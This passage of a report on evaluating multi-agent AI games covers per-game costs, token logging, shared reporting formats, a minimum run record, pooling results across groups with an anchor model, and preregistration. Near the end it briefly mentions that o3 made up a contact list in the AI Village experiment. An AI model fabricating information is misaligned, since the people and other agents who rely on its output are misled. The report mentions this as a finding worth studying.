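The average cost per task includes failed runs, which cost 20 to 54% more than successful ones on the Open Agent Leaderboard. Dividing this average by the success rate gives the cost per solved task, which is $11.70 for OpenAI Solo and $1.06 for Gemini 3 Pro.

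### What a volunteer can learn for $500

Suppose a volunteer runs a seven-player game with one winner. One expensive model costs $3.80 per game and six cheap ones cost 20 cents each, so a game costs $5. Distinguishing an agent that wins 20% of its games from an average player, who wins one in seven, takes 320 games by the earlier calculation. The table shows the cost of this and other comparisons.

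| Comparison | Games | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 30% against 1 in 7 | 47 | $235 |
| 25% against 1 in 7 | 96 | $480 |
| 20% against 1 in 7 | 320 | $1,600 |
| Two agents, one winning 20% and the other 1 in 7, in separate games | 1,360 | $6,800 |

With $500, the volunteer can play 100 games. That is enough to distinguish an agent that wins 25% of its games from chance, but an agent that wins 20% would give a significant result only a little over a third of the time. A non-significant result would be inconclusive, because an agent that wins 20 of 100 games has a 95% interval of about 13% to 29%, which includes both the chance level and twice that level.

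The number of models matters as much as the number of games. In 100 games with seven seats each, seven models can play 100 games each, but 49 models can play only about 14 each. A small team will usually learn more by testing fewer models.

Replacing the expensive model with a seventh cheap one cuts the cost to $1.40 per game, so $500 buys 357 games. The volunteer could then detect the 20% win rate, but would learn nothing about the expensive model. The other models' win rates would also be measured against different opponents. Under the Plackett–Luce formula, a player of skill 1.5 wins 20% of games against six players of skill 1. If one of those six had GPT-5.5's skill in Agent Island, 5.64, the same player would win only about 12%.

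A compromise is to include the expensive model in only some games. Fifty games with it cost $250, and the other $250 buys 178 games without it. The expensive model plays enough to reveal a win rate of 30%, and the six regular cheap models play 228 games each. Because those six play against both the expensive model and its replacement, one fit can rate all eight on the same scale.

Some strong agents cost far more than $3.80 per game. In Zhang and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6-Sol in Codex cost $40.53 per game of Brass: Birmingham, so $500 would pay for 12 games, not counting the cost of its two opponents. Qwen3.8-Max in the Qwen Code harness cost $89.25 per game of Wingspan, so the same budget would pay for five. With so few games, a volunteer could check whether the agent follows the rules and read its reasoning, but could rank it only if it were far better or worse than its opponents.

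Choosing matches or tasks carefully can make evaluations cheaper. When Plomecka and colleagues applied the Game Arena scheduler to an old chess tournament, it almost reproduced the full ranking of 18 models with 1,462 games instead of 6,120. Such savings come mostly from pairs far apart in skill, so the scheduler would save little for a volunteer who wants to compare two similar models. For benchmarks, Hugging Face describes a method that keeps only tasks with past pass rates of 30 to 70%. It cuts costs by a factor of 2 to 3.5 and roughly preserves the ranking, but the scores aren't comparable with those from the full benchmark.

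### Recording costs so that they stay useful

The same game can have several prices. Suppose it uses 200,000 fresh input tokens, 1.8 million cached ones and 50,000 output tokens, at $2, $0.20 and $10 per million. Its cost in dollars is

$$0.2 \times 2 + 1.8 \times 0.2 + 0.05 \times 10 = 1.26.$$

An evaluator who ignored the cache discount would report that the game cost $4.50 instead of $1.26. If the provider later halved its prices, the game would cost $0.63. A volunteer with $500 who relied on the $4.50 figure would expect to afford 111 games, but could afford 396 at the actual price and 793 after the price cut.

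Both problems occur in practice. HAL's paper notes that o3's price fell by 80% after the model was released. HAL also counted cached tokens at full price in a harness that uses caching, and SocialGym's cost estimates leave out caching too.

Cost per game is harder to report for subscriptions, because the volunteer pays a flat monthly fee for the coding agent. Dividing that fee by the number of games gives a figure that depends on what else the volunteer used the subscription for that month, and a group that pays by the token couldn't use it to plan a budget.

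Token counts stay the same when prices change. Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing input and output counts beside dollar costs so that readers can recalculate the cost at current prices. The most durable record lists, for each agent in each run, the fresh input tokens, the tokens written to the cache, the tokens read from it, and the output tokens, including any hidden reasoning. It also needs a dated price list, such as HAL's from September 24, 2025, so that readers can recover the original cost.

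Dollars from a single dated price list work best for comparing the costs of different models. Tokens are a poor measure for this because each model divides text differently and providers charge different prices. Zhang and colleagues found Kimi-K2.7-Code on the frontier in six of their ten games when they measured cost in tokens, but in none when they used dollars. GPT-5.6-Luna was on the frontier in three games by tokens and all ten by dollars. Token counts work best for following one model over time.

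In a multi-agent evaluation, an agent's cost also depends on the other players. If seven agents share a chat, a 1,000-token message from one adds 6,000 input tokens to the others' total, and more if the harness resends the history every turn. Resending the history also makes long sessions cost more. Arena measures costs from people's own sessions with agents, and it counts at most the first three tasks in each session so that models people use for longer don't look more expensive. A game organiser can record each player's tokens by round, along with who else was playing.

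The total should also include crashed runs, discarded trials and any models used as graders, since another group will probably have to pay for similar things. Logging all this is easiest from the start. SocialGym's early runs had no usage records, so its cost table uses the average cost per turn of the same model in the same game for them. That is a sensible estimate for a total, but it can't show whether those runs were unusually expensive.

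## What to report so that results can be compared and combined

Other groups can use a careful log only if they can find it and match it with their own. In 2026, three linked projects began collecting evaluation results from many sources in common formats. They work best for recording one model's score on a fixed set of questions, and none can yet fully describe a game between several agents.

### Every Eval Ever

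The EvalEval Coalition, a network of more than 500 people who work on evaluation, launched Every Eval Ever, a shared file format and public database, in February 2026. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes the format, in which each record covers one evaluation of one model. The record states who ran the evaluation, how they accessed the model, which settings they used and what each score means, including whether higher is better. An optional second file holds the prompt, output and score for every question or task. For agents, it can hold the full sequence of tool calls.

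By May 2026 the database contained about 230,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, drawn from 31 reporting formats. About 71% of the results came from alphaXiv, a site built around research papers. The total therefore reflects how many scores the project has gathered much more than how many evaluators have adopted the format.

Software checks that each submission has the required fields and valid data types, but it doesn't check the scores. Nobody can delete or silently change an accepted record. For example, the database keeps scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The scores differ because the evaluators used different harnesses.

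Few fields are required, so that old results with missing details can be included. More than 98% of the results therefore don't identify the service that ran the model, even though scores can vary with the service. The same result can also appear twice under different identifiers, so anyone who pools results has to remove duplicates first.

The format allows only one model per record. Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that it only partially supports multi-agent evaluations, and IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* lists the same limitation. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary* from July 2026, a reviewer who asked about evaluations that involve several models was told that a later, more modular version would support them. The project's public documentation doesn't yet describe such a version.

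In the meantime, a group could file seven records for a seven-player game, one for each seat, and give them all the same game number. But the format doesn't require a list of opponents or any link between the seats, so someone who downloaded the records could easily mistake one game for seven independent results.

### Hugging Face Community Evals

Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, displays scores where people choose models, on the model's page and on the benchmark's leaderboard. According to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, each score is stored in a small file in the model's repository, which only has to include the benchmark, the task and the score. Anyone can propose a score for any model, and the site labels it "community-provided" while the proposal is open.

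A "verified" badge means that the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's computing service with Inspect AI, an open-source evaluation framework. The badge is useful evidence that someone ran the test, but it doesn't show that the benchmark is sound or that the settings suited the model. On the Evaluation Cards site, described below, "verified" instead means that an organisation submitted the result through its own account, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Get a verified checkmark*. A developer could therefore get this mark for a score that nobody else has checked.

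The model's author can remove a disputed community score by closing the proposal, and the benchmark's maintainers can hide a model from their leaderboard. Both powers help remove mistakes and spam, but they also let a developer remove an accurate score that makes its model look bad. An evaluator can guard against this by also submitting the result to Every Eval Ever, where the developer can't delete it.

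The EvalEval Coalition has written a converter that copies results from its database to Hugging Face, with a link back to the full record. According to the coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, the converter currently handles four benchmarks, all question sets. It also skips models without a Hugging Face repository, which excludes many of the commercial models that community evaluators most want to test. Multi-agent results would be hard to interpret on Hugging Face anyway, because the results file has no field for opponents.

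### Evaluation Cards

Evaluation Cards combines the records from Every Eval Ever with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, define four signals that the site calculates:

- Reproducibility: whether a result includes the settings needed to run it again. The paper requires the temperature and the maximum output length, plus the harness, plan and limits for agents.
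- Completeness: how much of a 28-field description of the benchmark is filled in.
- Provenance: whether the score comes from the model's developer or an independent group.
- Comparability: whether scores for the same model and benchmark differ by more than 5%, and which settings differ.

Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric in the paper, 96.5% lacked at least one of the required settings. No agent result included the plan or the limits. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Several organisations had reported the same metric in 181 cases, and their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of them.

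The missing settings are a problem for anyone using the database, but some may appear in the original papers and have been left out when people copied the scores. The 5% threshold is also too crude for small samples. If two groups each run the same agent for 100 games and its true win rate is 50%, their measured win rates will differ by more than 5 percentage points over 40% of the time.

The live site has since grown to 134,652 results, of which 78% leave at least one setting undisclosed, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*. The drop from 96.5% doesn't show that reporting has improved, because the site now checks eight items, counts only those that apply to a given result, and covers a different collection.

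### A shared harness and official guidance

Zhu and colleagues want evaluators to share the test setup as well as the reporting format. In their proposal, each benchmark supplies its own instructions and tools, and an environment that evaluators can reset to the same state. A common harness manages memory, handles tool calls and reads replies the same way for every model. Reports would include correctness, steps, tokens and time. They would also sort failures into shared categories and, for multi-agent evaluations, describe communication between the agents. The specification would have numbered versions, and evaluators wouldn't directly compare scores from different versions.

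Holding the harness fixed is the right way to compare models within one experiment. Handling model calls, tools and memory in the same way does not seem enough to keep scores from different harnesses comparable, although Zhu and colleagues also suggest that it would be. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, changing only the layout of a persona changed one model's cooperation rate by 78 points.

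A fault in a shared harness can also affect every model tested with it. Zhu and colleagues cite the shared harness of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) as evidence that their proposal is feasible, but that harness left about half of its airline conversations ungraded.

Official guidance is less prescriptive. In January 2026 the US standards agency NIST released AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations of language models and agents, which was open for comment until March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the draft's practices are voluntary and cover choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. One response from Princeton, *NIST benchmark reliability*, urges the agency to make reliability an explicit goal of evaluation alongside accuracy.

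In July, a network of nine countries and the EU published a guide for outside evaluators.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) excludes agentic evaluations from its scope but notes that many of its practices apply to them.

Some of its advice carries over well to games between agents. Evaluators should grade every model in the same way, even when they adapt the prompts to get the best from each one. They should also document every revision of the test, including why it was made and how it affected the results. For tuned prompts like those in AI Diplomacy, readers could then see how many attempts came before the final score.

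### A minimum record for a multi-agent run

A field belongs in a minimum record if another group would need it to make a useful comparison. Suppose a group wants to know how well Model A plays a seven-player game in which the players talk, vote each other out and finally choose a winner. The table gives an invented record for game 118, which failed.

| Field | Entry for game 118 | What another group can do with it |
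|---|---|---|
| Model in each seat | Seat 1: Model A, snapshot of September 14, 2026, high reasoning effort. Seats 2–4: Model B, snapshot of August 2, 2026. Seats 5–7: Model C, open weights, 8-bit, with a file digest | Test the same models, or notice that one has changed |
| Host of each seat | Seats 1–4: the developers' own services. Seats 5–7: the group's server | Separate a change of model from a change of host |
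| Harness | Public code, commit 7c2d9e1, for all seats | Run the original code, or measure the effect of another harness |
| Prompts | Full text for each seat, version 4, with versions 1–3 and the reasons for each change. No memory from earlier games | Test a rewording, and see how much tuning came first |
| Opponents and seating | The same six opponents in every game. Seats drawn with seed 118 | Judge the win rate against this particular field |
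| Stopping rule | The game ends with the final vote. The experiment ends after 250 games | Check that the group didn't stop at a lucky moment |
| Budget | 50,000 output tokens per seat, 4,000 per reply, two retries after a connection error | Give other agents the same allowance |
| Runs started | 250 started, 200 finished | Find out whether any games are missing |
| Failures | Model A's reply exceeded the limit in round 3, and the software ended the game without a winner | Apply one rule for failures to every group's games |
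| Human interventions | None | Separate the agents' work from people's help |
| Grader | Vote counter, version 1.3 | Grade old and new games in the same way |
| Logs | Every message, vote, error and token count, with its time and seat | Recalculate the results and look for unreported faults |

A commit identifies one exact version of the code. The group needs to list the model, host and prompt separately for each seat, as well as the harness if entrants bring their own, because a change to any opponent can alter Model A's win rate.

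Budget, failures and runs started need separate fields because evaluation software often handles them automatically. For example, METR's *Eval Set Config Reference* describes a cost cap for a whole set of evaluations. When spending reaches the cap, the software cancels unfinished work without scoring it. It also retries a failed task up to ten times by default. Both settings are reasonable, but if long games are more likely to be unfinished at the cap, the completed games will overrepresent short ones. A reader who sees only the completed games can't detect this.

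### Pooling results from three groups

Suppose two other groups also test Model A, each with its own prompts and its own six opponents. The groups' raw win rates aren't comparable, because one group may have chosen much stronger opponents. To link the results, all three groups test an *anchor*, a small open-weight model that each group runs with the same stored weights, prompt and settings. In each group, the anchor takes Model A's place in a separate set of games against that group's six opponents. The groups report the following results.

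| | Model A's wins | Anchor's wins | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 60 of 200 (30%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 2.4 |
| Group 2 | 28 of 200 (14%) | 16 of 200 (8%) | 1.9 |
| Group 3 | 100 of 200 (50%) | 44 of 200 (22%) | 3.5 |

The odds are the number of wins divided by the number of losses, and the last column divides Model A's odds by the anchor's. Under the Plackett–Luce model, this ratio doesn't depend on the opponents. If Model A has skill $\lambda_A$, the anchor has skill $\lambda_K$ and the opponents' skills add up to $S$, then

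$$\frac{\text{odds for A}}{\text{odds for anchor}} = \frac{\lambda_A / S}{\lambda_K / S} = \frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_K}.$$

Model A's low win rate in Group 2's results therefore mostly reflects strong opponents, since the anchor also did badly there. The three ratios are much closer together than the raw win rates.

They may still differ for reasons other than chance, such as the prompts. Let $y_g$ be the natural logarithm of group $g$'s odds ratio. A standard model for pooling is

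$$y_g = \mu + u_g + e_g,$$

where $\mu$ is the average effect across groups, $u_g$ is a lasting difference between group $g$ and that average, and $e_g$ is random variation in its games. The variance of $u_g$ is the between-group variance $\tau^2$. The variance of $e_g$ is approximately

$$v_g = \frac{1}{\text{A's wins}} + \frac{1}{\text{A's losses}} + \frac{1}{\text{anchor's wins}} + \frac{1}{\text{anchor's losses}}.$$

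The pooled average weights each group by $1/(v_g + \tau^2)$. Here a standard estimate of $\tau^2$ is 0.03, and the pooled odds ratio is 2.7. Its 95% interval is 1.9 to 3.8, slightly wider than the 2.0 to 3.7 obtained by ignoring the differences between groups.

Even that interval is too narrow, because it assumes $\tau^2$ is known, and $\tau^2$ can't be estimated well from three groups. A common correction for small numbers of groups gives 1.2 to 5.8. Model A is therefore probably better than the anchor, but how much better is very uncertain. Against six copies of the anchor, it would win about 31% of its games, with an interval of 17% to 49%.

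More games would reduce $v_g$ but not $\tau^2$, so recruiting more groups is the best way to narrow the interval. Groups that share every game's record can also fit one statistical model to all the games instead of pooling three summaries. NIST's report AI 800-3 uses such statistical models to separate sources of variation in the scores of 22 language models on three benchmarks.

### What happens when one field is missing

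Game 118 comes from Group 3, which started 250 games with Model A. In 50 of them, Model A exceeded the length limit and the software ended the game. Group 3 left these games out of its win rate, while the other groups counted such failures as losses. None of the anchor's games failed.

If Group 3 had followed the same rule, Model A would have won 100 of its 250 games, or 40% instead of 50%, and the group's odds ratio would have been 2.4 instead of 3.5. The pooled ratio would have fallen from 2.7 to 2.3. The estimate of $\tau^2$ would have fallen from 0.03 to zero, because the apparent disagreement between the groups came from how they counted failures.

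Without the fields for failures and runs started, nobody could discover this. Group 3's record would show 100 wins in 200 games, and analysts would probably look for an explanation in its prompts or opponents. Running more games wouldn't help, because Group 3 would keep dropping the failed ones.

The record also needs the cause of each failure. A game can fairly count as a loss for an agent if the agent's own reply ended it, but not if it ended because a host went offline.

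Omitting the opponents could cause an even larger error. If someone compared Model A's games from Group 3 with the anchor's games from Group 2, the odds ratio would be 11.5, because Model A faced much weaker opponents than the anchor.

### Burden, secrecy and errors

A harness can record most of the twelve fields automatically, including the code version, the models, the seating, the token counts and the errors. Volunteers mainly need to explain their interventions and their changes to the prompts. This matters because, as Ghosh and colleagues note, evaluators have rarely adopted documentation that requires them to fill in new forms by hand.

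Groups could also choose among three tiers of reporting, depending on how they want others to use their results.

| Tier | What the group publishes | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Models, hosts, harness version, opponents, limits, interventions, and counts of games started, finished and failed | Readers can tell what the group tested and whether games are missing |
| Open | The basic record plus the code, prompts, grader and logs | Others can reanalyse the results or try to reproduce them |
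| Poolable | The open record plus results for a shared anchor and a plan published in advance | Others can combine the results with their own |

Every Eval Ever accepts nearly empty records, which helps it grow but leaves many results with too little detail for a fair comparison. Tiers would keep the entry requirements low while letting readers know the minimum detail to expect from a record. A one-off experiment such as the AI Village could reach the open tier even though nobody can repeat it.

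Full disclosure can also spoil a test. Developers may train on published questions, and entrants can tune their agents against opponents whose prompts are published. The International Network's guide suggests keeping questions or answers private for this reason. NIST has started a programme that tests models on unseen data, starting with those that process images, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test*.

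Organisers can publish a cryptographic hash of the private material before the event and the material itself afterwards, so that outsiders can confirm nobody changed it in between. This works well for a tournament with an end date but less well for a permanent leaderboard, where outsiders may have to wait years to check for faulty questions.

A complete record can still contain a wrong score, as HAL's did. An EvalEval Coalition guide warns that "reproducible in principle" doesn't mean "reproduced". Disclosure is useful because it lets other people find such errors.

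For example, Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 tests from HELM, an established collection of benchmarks, and compared every answer with the official records. They found two causes of differences that the average scores alone would have hidden. On one reasoning test, the official records for a model called Pythia contained empty answers, all scored as zero, while the new run produced real answers whose scores were low but not all zero. On another test, the official and new runs had used different questions because a change in the data software had altered the order of the rows.

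The strongest argument against standardising the test itself is that it can hide how much the result depends on the setup. If all three groups in the example had used the same prompt and harness, their results would probably have agreed more closely, and $\tau^2$ would have been smaller. The pooled estimate would have looked more certain but applied only to that prompt and harness. Groups that want to know whether a finding holds more widely should share the record format, the anchor and the rule for failures, but let the prompts and harnesses differ. Those that only want to compare models in one setup can follow Zhu and colleagues' proposal.

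### Publishing the plan first

A complete record of the finished games doesn't show which analyses a group tried before choosing one to report. A group can address this by preregistering, which means publishing its main question, number of games, measure of success and rule for handling failures before it starts. The Evaluation Cards format has a field for a link to such a plan, but Ghosh and colleagues found it empty for all 635 benchmarks in their collection.

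Fixing the number of games in advance matters because a group that keeps checking its results has several chances to mistake luck for a real difference. Suppose two agents are equally good, and a group tests for a difference after every 20 games, up to 100. If it stops as soon as the result is significant at the 5% level, it will report a false difference about 14% of the time.

A volunteer can register the plan without a formal registry by publishing it in a dated public post or a commit to a public code repository before the first game that counts. The plan should also list any trial games, since a group could otherwise play until it found a promising result and then register a plan to test it. The group can change the plan later if it dates and explains each change.

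Preregistration suits exploratory projects less well. The AI Village team couldn't have planned to study a made-up contact list before o3 produced one. Such a discovery is still worth reporting, and another group can then preregister a test of how often false information spreads between agents.

In the pooling example, a very short plan would have prevented the disagreement. The three groups only needed to agree in advance that a game counts as a loss for any agent whose own reply ends it.
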